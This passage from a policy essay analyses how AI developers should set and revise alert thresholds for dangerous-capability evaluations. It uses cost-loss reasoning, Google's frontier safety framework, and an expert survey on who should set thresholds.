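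Woo compares responses by their benefit-cost ratio, *R* = *P* × *L*/*C*, where *P* is the probability of the event. A response is worthwhile if *R* exceeds 1. But both *P* and *L*/*C* could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so Woo gives each range of *R* a level of confidence that the benefits exceed the costs. He suggests 60% if *R* is between 1 and 2, 70% between 2 and 5, 80% between 5 and 10, and 90% above 10. He calls these figures illustrative and leaves the decision to officials, who may be more or less averse to risk.

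The next table applies this to the imaginary developer. The third column shows the most the developer should spend on precautions that would prevent the whole loss, and the last two columns are about the $50 million precautions.

| Evidence | Chance of a crossing | Most worth spending | *R* | Woo's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.45% | $4.5 million | 0.09 | No action |
| Marginal alarm | 4.9% | $49 million | 0.97 | No action |
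| Strong alarm | 38% | $380 million | 7.6 | 80% |
| Two independent alarms | 57% | $570 million | 11 | 90% |

Further testing is most valuable when the decision is close, so an alarm that narrowly fails to justify the precautions is still a very good reason to run a harder test. Here, doing nothing would cost about $49 million on average, and taking precautions would cost $50 million. A $10 million test that settled the question would reduce the expected cost to about $12 million, because the developer would rarely need to take the precautions.

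The developer should judge each additional measure by the loss that remains after the measures already in place. If a filter already prevents 80% of the harm, only $200 million of the expected loss is left. A $50 million delay then has a cost-loss ratio of 25%. A strong alarm would still justify the delay, but an alarm of unknown strength would not.

Google describes its graded responses in words instead of numbers. When a model reaches one of the lower, tracked levels, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it adds a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends stronger protection against theft for some critical levels than for others. For cyber attacks, it says higher security would probably hold back innovation too much to be justified. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional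 security despite substantial costs. These are cost-loss comparisons, but readers can't check them without Google's estimates.

The time needed to respond also affects how large the safety buffer should be. The earlier buffer of 12 points, from an alert threshold of 58 to a critical score of 70, covers only the four months between assessments, so an alarm might come just before a model reaches the critical score. If safeguards take three months to prepare, the buffer has to cover seven months of progress, or 21 points, and the alert threshold should be 49. If progress also doubles to six points a month, the threshold should be 28, and a great many harmless models might then set off the alarm.

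Testing every month would allow an alert threshold of 46 at the faster pace. Designing the safeguards in advance would shorten the lead time and allow an even higher threshold. Because an early alarm calls mainly for preparation, the developer should base the threshold on the cost of preparing, which is usually much lower than the cost of halting a release.

### Revising a threshold after an alarm

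Google can update an alert threshold when a model turns out to be "distant from a CCL" (critical capability level). This could correct a badly placed threshold, but it could also stop inconvenient alarms.

A false alarm is not in itself a good reason to raise the threshold. At the best threshold, alarms set off by the weakest qualifying results should be true about as often as the cost-loss ratio, which is 5% in the example, so about 19 in 20 of them should be false. A developer that raised its threshold after every false alarm would soon miss crossings it ought to catch.

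Even if six alarms in a row prove false, that is weak evidence against the evaluation, because such a run is only 1.8 times as likely at a false-alarm rate of 30% as at 10%. The number of alarms is more informative, since 60 assessments should produce about 18 false alarms at the higher rate and six at the lower one.

A harder test of what the model can do gives better evidence. Suppose a model scores 60, above the alert threshold of 58, and further tests show that the critical level is a score of about 85, not 70 as the developer had thought. Raising the threshold to 73 would keep the 12-point buffer. This is recalibration, because the developer has learned what the scores mean. If the developer still thought the critical score was 70 but raised the threshold to 64, the buffer would shrink to six points, or two months of progress. Assessments are four months apart, so a model could reach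 the critical level between them without setting off the alarm.

Google does not define "distant", so outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of change it had made. They could learn more if Google published the old and new buffers, in months of expected progress, and the test results behind the change.

A fair procedure should also let the developer lower the threshold. A developer that runs harder tests only after alarms will find thresholds that are too low much more often than thresholds that are too high. It could correct this bias by occasionally running the harder test on a model that scored just below the threshold. If that model proves to be close to the critical level, the developer should lower the threshold.

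If every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, no alarm threshold will separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones, and the developer needs a harder test.

A developer may also raise its threshold because safeguards have become more expensive or its leaders have become more willing to accept risk. Both increase its cost-loss ratio, so a higher threshold follows. But raising the threshold is a decision to accept more misses, and the developer should not present it as a technical correction. It should also finish responding to the current alarm under the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models. Otherwise, people who want to release a model could raise the threshold to remove the alarm that is delaying it.

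### Who should set the threshold

Engineers can estimate hit rates and false-alarm rates, but the cost-loss ratio depends on how much weight people give to harm that falls on others. The Frontier Model Forum writes that setting explicit limits on risk will involve difficult value judgements and should follow a discussion among many parties. The same is true of setting alert thresholds derived from costs and losses.

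Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take their survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did. The table shows the respondents' average agreement, on the same scale from −2 to 2, with five answers to the question of who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
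| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts were most worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks (1.44). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56). To judge whether a model had exceeded a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies (0.79). They gave only moderate support to using cost-benefit analysis to set risk limits (0.59), about the same as for using expert opinion or the limits in other industries. On average they were neutral about whether exceeding such a limit should automatically block a release, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable.

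These opinions are two years old, and about a quarter of the participants skipped the question of who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Still, opposition to leaving the decision to companies was strong, which fits the cost-loss argument that a company has too little reason to count losses that would fall on others.

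A panel could set a range for the cost-loss ratio, or limit how many crossings a developer may miss, and leave the developer to work out the alert threshold for each test. An auditor could then check the calculation and any later revision. Some experts in the survey doubted that members of the public know enough about the technology to contribute usefully. That is a good reason to leave the error rates to specialists, but people without technical training can still judge how many needless delays they would accept to avoid one missed crossing.
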